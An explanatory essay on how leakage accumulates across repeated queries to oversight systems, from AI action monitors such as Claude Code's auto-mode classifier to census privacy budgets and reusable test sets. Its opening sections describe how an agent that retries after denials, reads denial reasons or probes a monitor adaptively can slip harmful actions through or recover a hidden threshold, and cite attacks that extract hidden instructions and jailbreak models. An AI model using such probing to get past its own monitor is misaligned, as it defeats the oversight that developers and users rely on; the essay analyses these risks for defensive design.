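# Cumulative leakage across repeated queries to an AI oversight system

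## Overseers that answer many questions, and how leakage is measured

An AI oversight system, or *overseer*, is any system that answers queries in order to judge or restrict another party. Examples include filters that screen requests to a chatbot, monitors that approve an AI agent's actions, reward models that score a model's outputs during training, and test sets that developers use to check whether a model has improved.

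Designers mostly check an overseer one answer at a time, asking how often a monitor lets a harmful action through or how much a single reply reveals about private data. A *per-answer guarantee* is a bound on the harm or leakage from one answer taken alone. But almost everyone who consults an overseer does so more than once. Whoever receives the answers can use them to choose the next query, and the whole series may reveal far more than any one answer does. Cumulative leakage is the total amount the series reveals. Much of the theory for measuring it comes from computer security, where researchers study how much of a secret a program's visible outputs reveal.

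### A monitor and a party that can try again

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands and edits files on a user's machine. In its "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, checks each potentially damaging action before it happens and either allows or blocks it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked agent receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to look for a safer path, then tries again. Three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, stop the agent and bring in a human. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the standard setting on most of the company's plans. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a similar system in Google's Chrome browser, where a "critic" model approves or rejects each step a browsing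 agent proposes and sends feedback after a rejection so the agent can replan.

A decent reason to allow retries is that long tasks would rarely finish if every false alarm ended the session. The Claude Code classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. At that rate, a task with 200 such calls would more likely than not have at least one false alarm.

The *transcript* is the full sequence of queries and answers up to a given point. A query is *adaptive* if someone chooses it based on earlier answers. *Composition* is the rule for combining bounds on single answers into a bound on the whole series. Database designers rely on such a rule when they set a privacy budget, which is a cap on the total privacy loss over all answers.

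Composition matters even for a simple error rate. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and after repairs it missed 7% of them. Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate on ordinary traffic. If misses were independent, an agent that made three harmful attempts would get at least one through about 20% of the time, and an agent that made twenty over a session would do so about 77% of the time. These figures are not forecasts, because misses are not independent in practice. An identical command will usually get an identical verdict, which lowers the true chance of success, while an agent that reads the reason for each denial can adjust its next attempt, which raises it. The 7% figure alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

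### What repeated answers can carry

Three different things can flow out of a long transcript, and a limit on one of them may do nothing about the others.

One thing that can leak is **forbidden knowledge**, the material an overseer is meant to withhold. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) attacked seven language models to recover developers' hidden instructions, get harmful replies past safety training, and recover articles that the researchers had made the models unlearn. Attackers who saw only the text of the replies needed about a thousand queries. When they could also see the probabilities the model assigned to its words, they needed about a hundred, and with the model's full written reasoning, they needed a few dozen.

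Repeated answers can also reveal facts about the overseer itself, such as its rule, threshold or training data. For example, a monitor might block any payment above a hidden limit, which is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. One verdict reveals little about the limit, but ten are enough to identify it if each new payment splits the remaining range in half. Someone who had to choose all the test payments in advance, rather than adapting each one to earlier verdicts, would need 1,023 of them to be sure of the limit.

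Another concern is **influence**, where the untrusted party gives the answers, and the answers steer what the receiver believes or does. The standard case is an AI oracle, a system that only answers questions. If the answerer shares a code with an accomplice, the answers also form a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. The designers of both monitors guarded against a small-scale version of influence. Anthropic strips the agent's prose out of what the classifier reads, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and Parker reports that Chrome's critic gets only metadata about the proposed action, never the raw web page. Counting bits helps only a little against influence, because a single "allow" is one bit whether it permits a file listing or the deletion of a production database.

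### Feedback to the query and feedback to the world

People use the word "feedback" for two effects of the classifier's decisions that need different mathematics. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent rewrites it and the repository stays the same, so only the next query changes. An allowed command runs and may delete a branch or overwrite a file, in which case the next query is about a different repository.

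The usual theory of leakage starts from a fixed table that lists, for each value of the secret, the probability of each visible output. *Probabilistic Information Flow*, by Alvim, Andrés and Palamidessi, uses an online shop to show that there is no such fixed table when the secret comes after the output and depends on it. The seller offers a product that is cheap or expensive with equal probability, and either a poor or a rich buyer then takes it. Everyone sees the product, but the buyer's identity is secret. The probability that the product was cheap, given that the buyer was poor, is 2/5 under one set of shopping habits and 1/4 under another, even though the seller behaves the same way in both cases. The paper handles such cases with a richer model, channels with memory and feedback. The measures that follow assume the easier situation, in which the secret is settled before the questioning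 starts.

### Average bits, and the chance of a correct guess

The older measure is *mutual information*, the average number of bits that an answer reveals about a secret. It starts from Shannon entropy, which expresses uncertainty about a secret S as

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of each possible value s. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a uniformly random 32-bit number has 32. If H(S|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once someone has seen the answer Y, then the mutual information is

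I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y).

A program that prints the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit number leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 unknown by this measure, which matches intuition.

Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist, showed in a 2009 paper that mutual information can make a program look much safer than it is. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduces the paper's central pages for students. In Smith's example, a program checks the last three bits of a random 128-bit key. If all three are zero, it prints the entire key. Otherwise it prints the number 1. An attacker who sees the output can therefore name the key correctly an eighth of the time. Yet the mutual information between the key and the output is only about 16.2 bits, which suggests that roughly seven eighths of the key's information stays hidden.

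Another program always prints only the last 17 bits of the key. By mutual information it is the worse of the two, at 17 bits, but the attacker's chance of guessing the key is then a negligible one in 2¹¹¹. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, attributes the mistake to averaging. Shannon designed his measure for sending many messages over a noisy line, where averages matter, whereas an attacker may need to guess correctly only once.

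Smith's replacement starts from the attacker's best single guess. Call the probability that this guess is right V(S) before any answer, and V(S|Y) the expected probability after seeing one. *Min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of the factor by which the answer raises that chance:

log₂ [ V(S|Y) / V(S) ].

The program that prints the key one time in eight now scores about 125 bits out of 128. Three bits remain, which matches the one-in-eight chance of a correct guess. The program that prints 17 bits still scores 17.

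This measure can also mislead when the attacker gets more than one guess. A third program always prints all but the last three bits of the key. Its min-entropy leakage is also 125 bits, because a single guess is again right one time in eight. But its output always narrows the key to eight candidates. If a login page allows eight attempts, an attacker who sees the third program's output always finds the key, whereas one who sees the first program's output still finds it only about one time in eight.

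Smith's program prints the same output each time it is queried about the same key, so a second answer adds nothing. If the program instead makes a fresh random draw on each query and prints the key with probability 1/8, the mutual information of one answer is almost unchanged, at exactly 16 bits. But after twenty queries, there is a 93% chance that the program has printed the key.

### How single answers combine

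Two answers together can leak information even when each alone has zero min-entropy leakage. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, consider a secret bit that is 1 with probability 0.9, and an overseer whose replies report the bit correctly 90% of the time. After one reply, the attacker's best guess is still 1, whatever the reply was, and is still right 90% of the time, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. After two replies, the attacker can guess 0 when both replies are 0, which raises the chance of a correct guess to 97.2%. Measured by mutual information, even a single reply leaks about 0.21 bits.

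Two replies can together reveal a secret even when each has zero mutual information with it and zero min-entropy leakage. Let the secret S be a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first reply is a bit U, chosen by a fair coin flip independent of S. The second reply is the exclusive-or of S and U, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Each reply alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever S is, so it reveals nothing about S. But the two replies match when S is 0 and differ when S is 1, so anyone who sees both can determine S.

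Kawamoto and colleagues give this as a counterexample to their own bounds, and the assumption it breaks is independence. Once the secret is fixed, the outcome of one reply must have no influence on the other, or in symbols

p(y₁, y₂ | s) = p(y₁ | s) · p(y₂ | s).

In the example, when S is 0 the two replies are 00 half the time and 11 half the time, while the product on the right gives each of the four possible pairs a probability of a quarter. This mismatch cannot occur if the overseer draws fresh, independent randomness for every reply. If the second reply used a new coin flip in place of U, all four pairs would be equally likely under either value of S, so nobody could learn anything about S from them. For a fixed list of queries, independence also ensures that the total mutual information is at most the sum of the mutual information for each reply, a composition rule that appears in *Strong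 Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2020).

Real overseers can lose this property without anyone noticing. A reused random seed is enough, and so is a memory of earlier replies.

Fresh randomness still isn't enough when the queries are adaptive and the guarantee is an average. Suppose one of 1,024 lockers holds a random 1,000-bit file. A query can either ask which locker is in use, which reveals 10 bits, or open a locker of the attacker's choice. As a first query, opening a locker reveals only about 1 bit on average, because the locker is almost certainly empty. But an attacker who first asks which locker is in use and then opens it learns 1,010 bits, far more than the 20 expected from two queries at 10 bits each. Kaneko and Baldwin's theoretical bound for adaptive attacks has this gap because it measures a query's leakage against what the attacker knows at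 the start. Their measured query counts don't depend on the bound.

The solution is to require each guarantee to hold even when the earlier answers are known. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves such a rule for *maximal leakage*, which is the largest min-entropy leakage an answer can cause over all starting beliefs. If the first answer leaks at most k₁, and the second leaks at most k₂ *for every possible first answer*, then the pair leaks at most k₁ + k₂. This rule resolves both puzzles because it counts the one full bit that the second exclusive-or reply leaks given U, and the roughly 1,000 bits that opening a locker can leak.

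Maximal leakage also never exceeds the logarithm of the number of different outputs an attacker could see, which gives a rough ceiling for the Claude Code monitor. A hundred verdicts of allow or block can form 2¹⁰⁰ different transcripts, so they leak at most 100 bits. Stopping the session at the twentieth denial allows far fewer transcripts and lowers the ceiling to about 69 bits. For a thousand verdicts, it lowers the ceiling from 1,000 bits to about 138. With this cap, the ceiling grows with the logarithm of the session's length instead of in proportion to it. Mestel proves that leakage from deterministic systems with finitely many internal states always grows in one of these two ways, and calls logarithmic growth safe and linear growth dangerous. Logarithmic growth isn't enough to make the monitor safe, because 69 bits are plenty to locate a hidden threshold, the count starts again with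 each new session, and the count leaves out the written reason that comes back with every denial.

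## Statistical databases with a privacy budget

Much of what researchers know about how leakage adds up comes from the problem of publishing statistics about people. The overseer here is a curator who holds confidential records and has to answer questions such as how many residents of a town have diabetes, without revealing any one resident's record. Counts that look harmless individually can reveal a person's record when combined. If a curator reports that 214 of a company's employees have a certain illness, and then that 213 employees other than Maria have it, anyone who sees both counts can subtract them and learn that Maria has it too.

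*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) describes this trick, known as a differencing attack, and an obvious patch, which is to add a random error of −1, 0 or 1 to every answer. The patch fails against anyone who can ask the same question many times, because the errors average out. A curator could refuse repeated questions, but in 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that no such fix can work if the curator still answers enough questions accurately.

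### Why accurate answers run out

Dinur and Nissim consider a database with one bit for each of n people, as *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) explains. Each query counts how many people in a chosen subset have a 1. The curator may return any number within some distance E of the true count. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) states their first theorem, that an attacker with enough answers can rebuild the database with at most 4E wrong entries.

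The proof is short if the attacker has an answer for every possible subset. The attacker picks any candidate database whose counts all lie within E of the curator's answers. At least one exists, because the true database qualifies. Some people may have a 1 in the true database and a 0 in the candidate. The true count for this group is its size, and the candidate's count is zero. The curator's answer lies within E of both, so the group contains at most 2E people. The same limit applies to people with a 0 in the true database and a 1 in the candidate, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and answers accurate to within 50, the attacker gets at least 98% of the database right. The proof works for any error of limited size, including ordinary rounding.

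Nobody can ask about every subset of 10,000 people, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. The more famous theorem needs far fewer queries. As *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) states it, on the order of n log n random queries are enough, provided the errors are small compared with √n. The square root comes from how much random counts vary. If two databases disagree about a sizeable fraction of the people, their counts on a random subset will typically differ by roughly √n, and a much smaller error can't hide the difference.

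*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports an attack of this type on Diffix, a real query system that adds noise to its answers. The original attack needed a complete list of the identifiers in the database, which an outsider may not have, so the researchers also ran simulations to test whether the list was necessary. In these simulations, the size of the database made little difference to the attack's accuracy.

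### The Census Bureau attacks its own tables

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 Census, many of them about single census blocks, and some blocks have only one resident. The Bureau treated tables as much safer than individual records. When it published records, it released only a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Abowd, Adams and colleagues, most of them current or former Bureau staff, tested this assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) by trying to reconstruct individual records from the tables.

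The team used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table shows that the only resident is White, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic, though no single table contains the full description. For larger blocks, the team treated each published count as an equation and used a computer to search for a set of records that satisfied all of them.

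Several different sets of records might fit the same tables, in which case an attacker couldn't tell which set was correct. So the team also calculated how far any two solutions for a block could differ. Using exact ages up to 21 and age groups above that, they found only one possible solution for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can do this check with public data alone. The paper also measures how much additional tables reveal. With 32 of the table sets, only 65% of blocks had a unique solution. Adding the other two, which give more detail on race, made the solution unique for another 14 million people.

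The rebuilt records have no names, and they come from a file in which the Bureau had already swapped some households between places. To do harm, an attacker must link them to a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and can then learn each person's race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues counted 3.4 million people in perfectly reconstructed blocks who were unique in their block by sex and age and differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity. An attacker could infer these people's race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

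Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, reject most of the Bureau's case. They show that reconstruction often requires only subtracting figures in one table from those in another, and say this is enough to reconstruct the records of everyone in 88% of occupied blocks. I don't think this should reassure the people in those blocks much, and Abowd and colleagues reply that a simpler attack is more worrying.

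They also use the point to make a stronger, historical argument. If arithmetic is enough, the Bureau almost certainly knew about the risk in 2010, so new technology doesn't explain why it changed its mind.

Their other main objection is to the Bureau's earlier, larger figures, that it could link 97% of people to a name and confirm about 78% of those links. But only 17.4% of people are unique in their block by sex and age group. If a block has ten non-Hispanic White women aged 22 to 24, any assignment of their ten names to the ten identical records passes the Bureau's check, so passing doesn't show that a name is on the right record. Muralidhar and Ruggles add that nobody has ever documented a real person's reidentification from the census tables.

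There is also a deeper disagreement about what counts as a disclosure. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* points out that an attacker can infer race and ethnicity even more precisely from data with the stronger protections of 2020. Neighbors tend to resemble each other, so a guess based on the rest of the block often works, and would work just as well on someone who never filled in the form. Abowd and colleagues accept this and count only what an attacker learns *because* the person's own record went into the tables. By that standard, the 3.4 million are much better evidence than the old percentages, because guessing the block's most common answer gets every one of them wrong. It is less clear how many of them a real attacker could have re-identified in 2010, since the commercial lists that the team bought matched the census on person, block, sex and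 age group for only 37% of usable records.

### A limit on what one person's record can change

Differential privacy turns this standard into a definition. Take two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and let M be the curator's randomized way of answering. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

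The privacy loss is ε (epsilon), and δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare outputs that reveal more. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no output can be more than about 1.105 times as likely with one version of Maria's record as with another. A curator can achieve this for a count by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak. The average error is 1/ε, which is 10 people here.

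The guarantee also holds under *post-processing*. Nothing anyone later does with the output, including combining it with outside information, can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the confidential data. The same stability limits overfitting when analysts reuse a dataset, and engineers rely on it to train models on private records.

A privacy budget does not suit every secret. A count can be useful while hardly depending on any one person, but a monitor that blocks payments above a hidden limit has to give verdicts that depend on the limit when payments are close to it. If moving the limit changed the probability of each verdict by a factor of at most 1.105, the monitor would be close to useless for those payments.

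### How the losses add up

Suppose an attacker asks k questions, each with loss ε, to learn whether the database is x or x′. The probability of the whole series of answers is the product of each answer's probability given the earlier answers. Each of these probabilities differs between x and x′ by a factor of at most e^ε, so their products differ by a factor of at most e^(kε). The total loss is therefore at most kε, a result called **basic composition**.

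The argument still holds if the attacker chooses each query after reading the earlier answers. Given the same earlier answers, the attacker asks the same next question whether the database is x or x′, so the choice of question gives no extra evidence about which it is. Each factor also stays within its bound whatever the earlier queries and answers were, which was not true of the average guarantee in the locker example.

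Basic composition is pessimistic for long series, because it assumes that every answer points the attacker in the right direction as strongly as possible. With ε = 0.1, even the most revealing kind of answer points the right way only 52.5% of the time. The evidence behaves like a random walk with a slight drift, and most steps cancel. **Advanced composition** uses this. For any small δ′ that the curator chooses, the total loss is at most

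ε √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

with an extra failure allowance of δ′. The first term covers the random fluctuations, which grow only with the square root of k, and the second covers the drift. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, give a sharper version that divides the second term by e^ε + 1, roughly halving it.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the best possible bound, one that holds for every mechanism and that some mechanisms actually reach. The key fact is that a biased coin is the worst case. For any two neighboring databases, anyone could simulate an answer with loss ε by processing one bit, which reports which database is real and is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). So k answers can reveal no more than k such bits. The total loss is at most ε* if the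 failure allowance is at least

δ* = Σⱼ C(k, j) · max(0, e^(jε) − e^(ε* + (k−j)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^k,

where j runs from 0 to k and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from k. A computer can evaluate this quickly when every answer has the same ε. The general problem, with many different losses, is intractable, so in practice people use approximations.

The table gives the total loss for ε = 0.1 and a failure allowance of 0.00001.

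| Queries | Basic | Advanced | Sharper advanced | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 | 20.2 | 17.8 |

For ten queries, the advanced rule gives a higher limit on the loss than simple addition does. For a thousand, its limit is 25.7, about a quarter of the simple sum, but a loss that large still allows a series of answers about 140 billion times as likely with one version of Maria's record as with the other. Someone who first gave the true version odds of one in a million could end up more than 100,000 to 1 in favor of it. Even the optimal figure allows a ratio of about 54 million. These figures are upper limits, and a typical series would reveal much less. In the biased-coin case, the average loss after a thousand answers is about 5, a ratio of roughly 150.

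A curator who wants a total loss of 1 over a thousand queries must add more noise to each answer than a single query would need. Under basic composition, each answer has a loss of 0.001 and an average error of 1,000 people. Under advanced composition, the average error falls to about 160, which is tolerable in a count of a city's population but too large for a city block. The required noise then grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries. This fits Dinur and Nissim's finding that errors well below √n can't protect a database of n people against many more than n questions.

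### When the analyst also chooses how much to spend

All these bounds except the basic one require the curator to fix the number of queries and the loss of each in advance, even if the queries are chosen adaptively. Analysts rarely work like that. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who keeps asking questions until an answer exceeds some threshold. Nobody can say beforehand how many queries that will take, so the curator has no total to put in the formula.

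Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools, the *privacy filter*, which stops the session before the loss exceeds a fixed budget, and the *privacy odometer*, which reports a running upper bound on the loss without a fixed budget. Simply adding up the losses is valid for both, but applying the advanced composition formula to the losses so far is not automatically valid. For an odometer, the problem is that the formula allows a small chance that the loss exceeds the bound at one planned stopping point, and an analyst who can stop at any time has many chances to stop when the randomly fluctuating loss is above the bound. Rogers and colleagues proved that odometers must therefore sometimes give a slightly weaker bound, although the bound from their own odometer is never worse by more than a factor on the order of √(log log n) for a database of n people.

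Filters turned out to be cheaper. Whitehouse and colleagues showed that the curator can keep track of the sum of the squared losses, Σεᵢ², and stop before

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σεᵢ²) + ½ Σεᵢ²

exceeds the budget. For a hundred queries at 0.1, this gives 5.3, the same as the sharper advanced rule with everything fixed in advance. An analyst with that budget could ask fifty questions at 0.1, decide that rougher answers will do, and ask two hundred more at 0.05. Letting the analyst change plans costs essentially nothing, provided each answer keeps its promised loss given all the earlier ones.

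More recent work lets the privacy bound depend on the confidential data. For example, an analyst might reduce the noise until a result is accurate enough, then report how much privacy was lost. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, checked whether such after-the-fact guarantees still hold after post-processing. One popular definition, which allows the loss to exceed its reported bound with probability at most δ, does not ensure this. Suppose one rare output breaks the bound, and a common output only just meets it. Merging the two produces a common output that breaks the bound slightly. Räisä and colleagues offer a replacement without this problem, based on a different measure of the gap between two probability distributions. They could not determine whether a definition that other researchers proposed in 2025 has the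 same problem.

Software can keep track of a privacy budget. In *DDUO*, Abuah, Silence and colleagues (2021) built a Python library that tracks how strongly each value depends on the private data, and uses odometers and filters to add up the privacy loss from releasing it. They assume an "honest but fallible" programmer. A malicious one could bypass the library and read the data directly, and the library ignores side channels such as how long a program takes to run. Because a budget counts only recorded releases, it would miss both kinds of leak.

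### Data that respond to the answers

The records can also change between queries, because published figures can affect what people do. Composition theorems already handle a fair amount of this. In the game that Rogers and colleagues use to define adaptive composition, the adversary picks a new pair of databases before every answer, based on all the earlier answers. The curator always answers from the first database of each pair, or always from the second, and the adversary tries to work out which. As long as each pair differs in only one person's record, the usual bounds apply.

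These privacy guarantees can fail if one person's record changes other people's records by some route other than the published answers. Suppose a man with an infectious disease passes it on to forty colleagues. The databases with and without his infection differ in 41 records, so an answer with a nominal privacy loss of ε can have an actual loss of 41ε.

*Continual release* is the standard example of data that keep arriving. A health agency might publish the total number of infections every day for 1,024 days. If it adds fresh noise to each day's total, someone infected on the first day appears in all 1,024 totals and has a privacy loss of 1,024ε. The agency could instead add noise to each day's new cases and sum the results. Each person then affects only one noisy count, but after 1,024 days the accumulated error is about 32 times that of a single day. As a compromise, the agency can compute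 noisy counts for single days and for blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 days. Each day belongs to 11 blocks, so the loss is 11ε, and the agency can build any total from at most 10 blocks.

This scheme also works when an adversary chooses the new records after reading the published totals. Each block gets fresh noise, and the two possible histories still differ in only one person, so composition gives the same 11ε. Methods that reuse or correlate noise across days need a separate proof, because early answers may reveal part of the noise meant to protect later records. Denisov, McMahan and colleagues (2022) gave such a proof for a broad family of methods that use Gaussian noise to publish running sums and similar statistics.

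*The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks that require picking the largest of several running sums. Over T time steps, the error must be larger than for a single release by a factor of about T^(1/3), even if all the data are fixed in advance. The paper's algorithms nearly match that limit and remain private when an adversary chooses the data in response to earlier outputs, so such adaptive choices may not be the main source of the extra error.

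### Advertising budgets, and using them up on purpose

In online advertising, earlier results constantly affect later data, because advertisers use the results of one campaign to change the next. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has been drafting the Attribution API, a system to measure whether ads lead to purchases without tracking people across sites. A browser stores a record of the ads its user has seen. When the user buys something, the shop can request an encrypted report that connects the purchase to earlier ads. A separate service sums many reports and adds noise. Each browser keeps a separate privacy budget for each site that requests reports, and each budget covers data from a limited period.

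If a site reacts only to its own results, ordinary composition accounts for the leakage. Separate budgets fail when sites react to each other. Suppose site A learns something about a user from its own reports and uses it to choose which ads to show thousands of people. Site B then measures the effects of those ads. B's noise is large enough to hide one person's record, but not a change in thousands of records, so B may learn what A learned almost exactly, without that leakage counting against B's budget. Tholoniat and colleagues (2025) make this argument about the Attribution API and conclude that only a global budget, shared by all sites, gives a sound guarantee.

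When sites share a privacy budget, a hostile site could use it up by requesting reports it doesn't need, leaving nothing for its competitors. Once the budget is empty, the browser responds to requests with an encrypted report whose value is zero. An open refusal would leak information, because how quickly the budget runs down depends on which ads the user saw. The zero-value reports protect the user, but they make the competitors' ads look less effective than they are.

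Tholoniat and colleagues address this problem with Big Bird, a system they implemented in the Firefox browser. It sets quotas within the global budget and processes requests in batches to make better use of what remains. A quota per site helps only if an attacker can't easily get users to visit many different sites. The limit of twenty denials in Claude Code has a similar weakness, because anything that repeatedly causes the agent to attempt blocked actions can use up the allowance and stop legitimate work.

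### Budgets in actual use

Large organizations have chosen privacy budgets far above what the inventors of differential privacy had in mind. Muralidhar and Ruggles quote one of them, Cynthia Dwork, who in 2011 suggested values of ε such as 0.01, 0.1 or at most about 1.1. The Census Bureau started with 4.2 for the 2020 Census. Users complained that test data were too inaccurate, so the Bureau raised it to 10.6, then to around 19.5, and finally to 39.9 for individual demographic data. Apple used a value of 14 per day in one application, which Frank McSherry, another of the inventors, called "relatively pointless". Because that budget renews daily, the total has no upper limit.

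The figure e^39.9, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, is an upper limit on how much the answers can shift someone's odds. It doesn't measure how likely disclosure is, so Muralidhar and Ruggles are wrong to describe it as the odds of disclosure against non-disclosure. A limit that high provides almost no guarantee of privacy, so any real protection has to come from how the Bureau spread the noise over its tables. Abowd and colleagues report that the 2020 system defeated their reconstruction-based attacks. This is useful evidence about those attacks, but much weaker than a guarantee against all attacks.

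The US government has since abandoned the approach. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited "noise infusion" in every statistical product of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Under the order, agencies should preferably publish coarser statistics, for example by rounding or using broader categories, and may withhold figures as a last resort. According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), Census Bureau leaders interpret the ban as covering both differential privacy and the older practice of swapping households.

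Dinur and Nissim's theorem also covers rounding, because it applies to any error of limited size. Without noise, the agencies also can't use the composition rules, so they have to check each new table against everything they have already published. The safe alternative is to publish less. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports fears that statistics for neighborhoods and rural communities could disappear. By August, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), the order had delayed American Community Survey data indefinitely.

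## A test set that is consulted many times

Limiting how much one record can affect the answers also solves a problem that has little to do with privacy. Before training a model, developers usually set aside some labeled examples, called the test set or *holdout*. They fit the model to the rest, the training set, and use the holdout to estimate how accurate the model will be on new data. The holdout plays the role of the oversight system, with each model as a query and its score as the answer. Most developers consult it many times, keeping only the changes that raise the score.

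The secret in this case is which examples are in the holdout. A developer can learn something about them without doing harm, but if a model starts to fit chance features of those examples, its score stops predicting how it will do on other data. This is overfitting, and the theory of how it builds up over many queries is called *adaptive data analysis*.

If the developer chooses all the models before seeing any score, one test set can score a very large number of them accurately. For one fixed model, the chance that its score on n random examples is wrong by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n), by Hoeffding's inequality. For k fixed models, the chance that any score is that wrong is at most k times this bound. With 10,000 examples, the chance that a million fixed models all get scores within 3 percentage points of the truth is at least about 97%. This argument fails once the developer uses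 earlier scores to choose a model, because that model then depends on the test examples.

### Predicting coin flips

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst working on data with no pattern to find. They generated 20,000 examples, half for training and half for the holdout. Each example had 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label decided by a coin flip. No classifier can be right more than half the time on new data of this kind.

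The simulated analyst followed a common routine. It measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label in the training set, then checked the correlation against the holdout. It kept an attribute only if the two correlations had the same sign and both were at least as large as a typical chance correlation. Finally, it built a classifier that predicted the label by a vote of the 500 strongest attributes. This classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout.

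About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck. Within the holdout, each has a correlation of roughly 0.015 with the label. That is too weak to be useful on its own, but a classifier that combines all 500 as votes is right about 63% of the time on those particular examples. The first 10,000 queries to the holdout returned good answers. Only the last query was adaptive, and its answer was badly wrong.

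### Thresholdout

As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can query the holdout only through Thresholdout. A query is any rule that gives each example a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 if a model classifies the example correctly and 0 otherwise. The organizer chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget B. Thresholdout then handles each query as follows.

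1. It computes the query's average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between the two averages with the threshold, after adding random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average. The analyst could have computed that without help, and learns only that the two averages roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise, subtracts one from the budget and redraws part of the threshold's noise.
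5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise makes the whole exchange differentially private, and the composition rules need to count only the queries that reach step 4. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that if an analyst sees the data only through differentially private answers, the queries they choose will have nearly the same average on the sample as in the population. If swapping one example hardly changes which model the analyst submits, the analyst can't have built the model around that example. The theorem holds however the analyst works, because post-processing can't weaken the privacy guarantee. So the number of queries can grow exponentially with the holdout size n, as long as the number that overfit stays well below n².

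In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented essentially all overfitting to the holdout. When the researchers gave 20 attributes a real but weak link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier, so the noise that Thresholdout adds had not hidden the true pattern.

The simulation doesn't test the guarantee, though, because Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings than their proof requires. They say they did not intend the proof's values for direct use, and those values are impractical. To keep every error below 4 points over 1,000 queries with 95% confidence, their formula requires about 11 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one, while the simulated holdout had 10,000.

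### The Ladder

The website Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions. Participants submit predictions for a test set whose labels they can't see. The site scores each submission on one part of the test set and posts the result on a public leaderboard. It uses the other part once, at the end, to decide the winner.

A leaderboard's task is easier than Thresholdout's, because it only needs to show each participant's best result so far. Blum and Hardt (2015) built an algorithm around this in *The Ladder*. If a new submission beats the participant's lowest displayed error rate by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard displays the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old figure, so the participant never sees small changes.

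An error rate that starts at 1 or below can fall by a step of 0.05 at most 20 times. A list of the leaderboard's few changes therefore records everything it displayed over 1,000 submissions, and that list takes at most about 360 bits. A thousand exact scores on a test set of 4,000 labels could carry about 12,000 bits.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard's error can be around √(k/n). Increasing the number of submissions from a thousand to a million multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by about 32 and the Ladder's bound by about 1.3. No leaderboard can get its error below roughly √(log k / n), and the paper leaves open whether any method can close the gap between this limit and the Ladder's bound.

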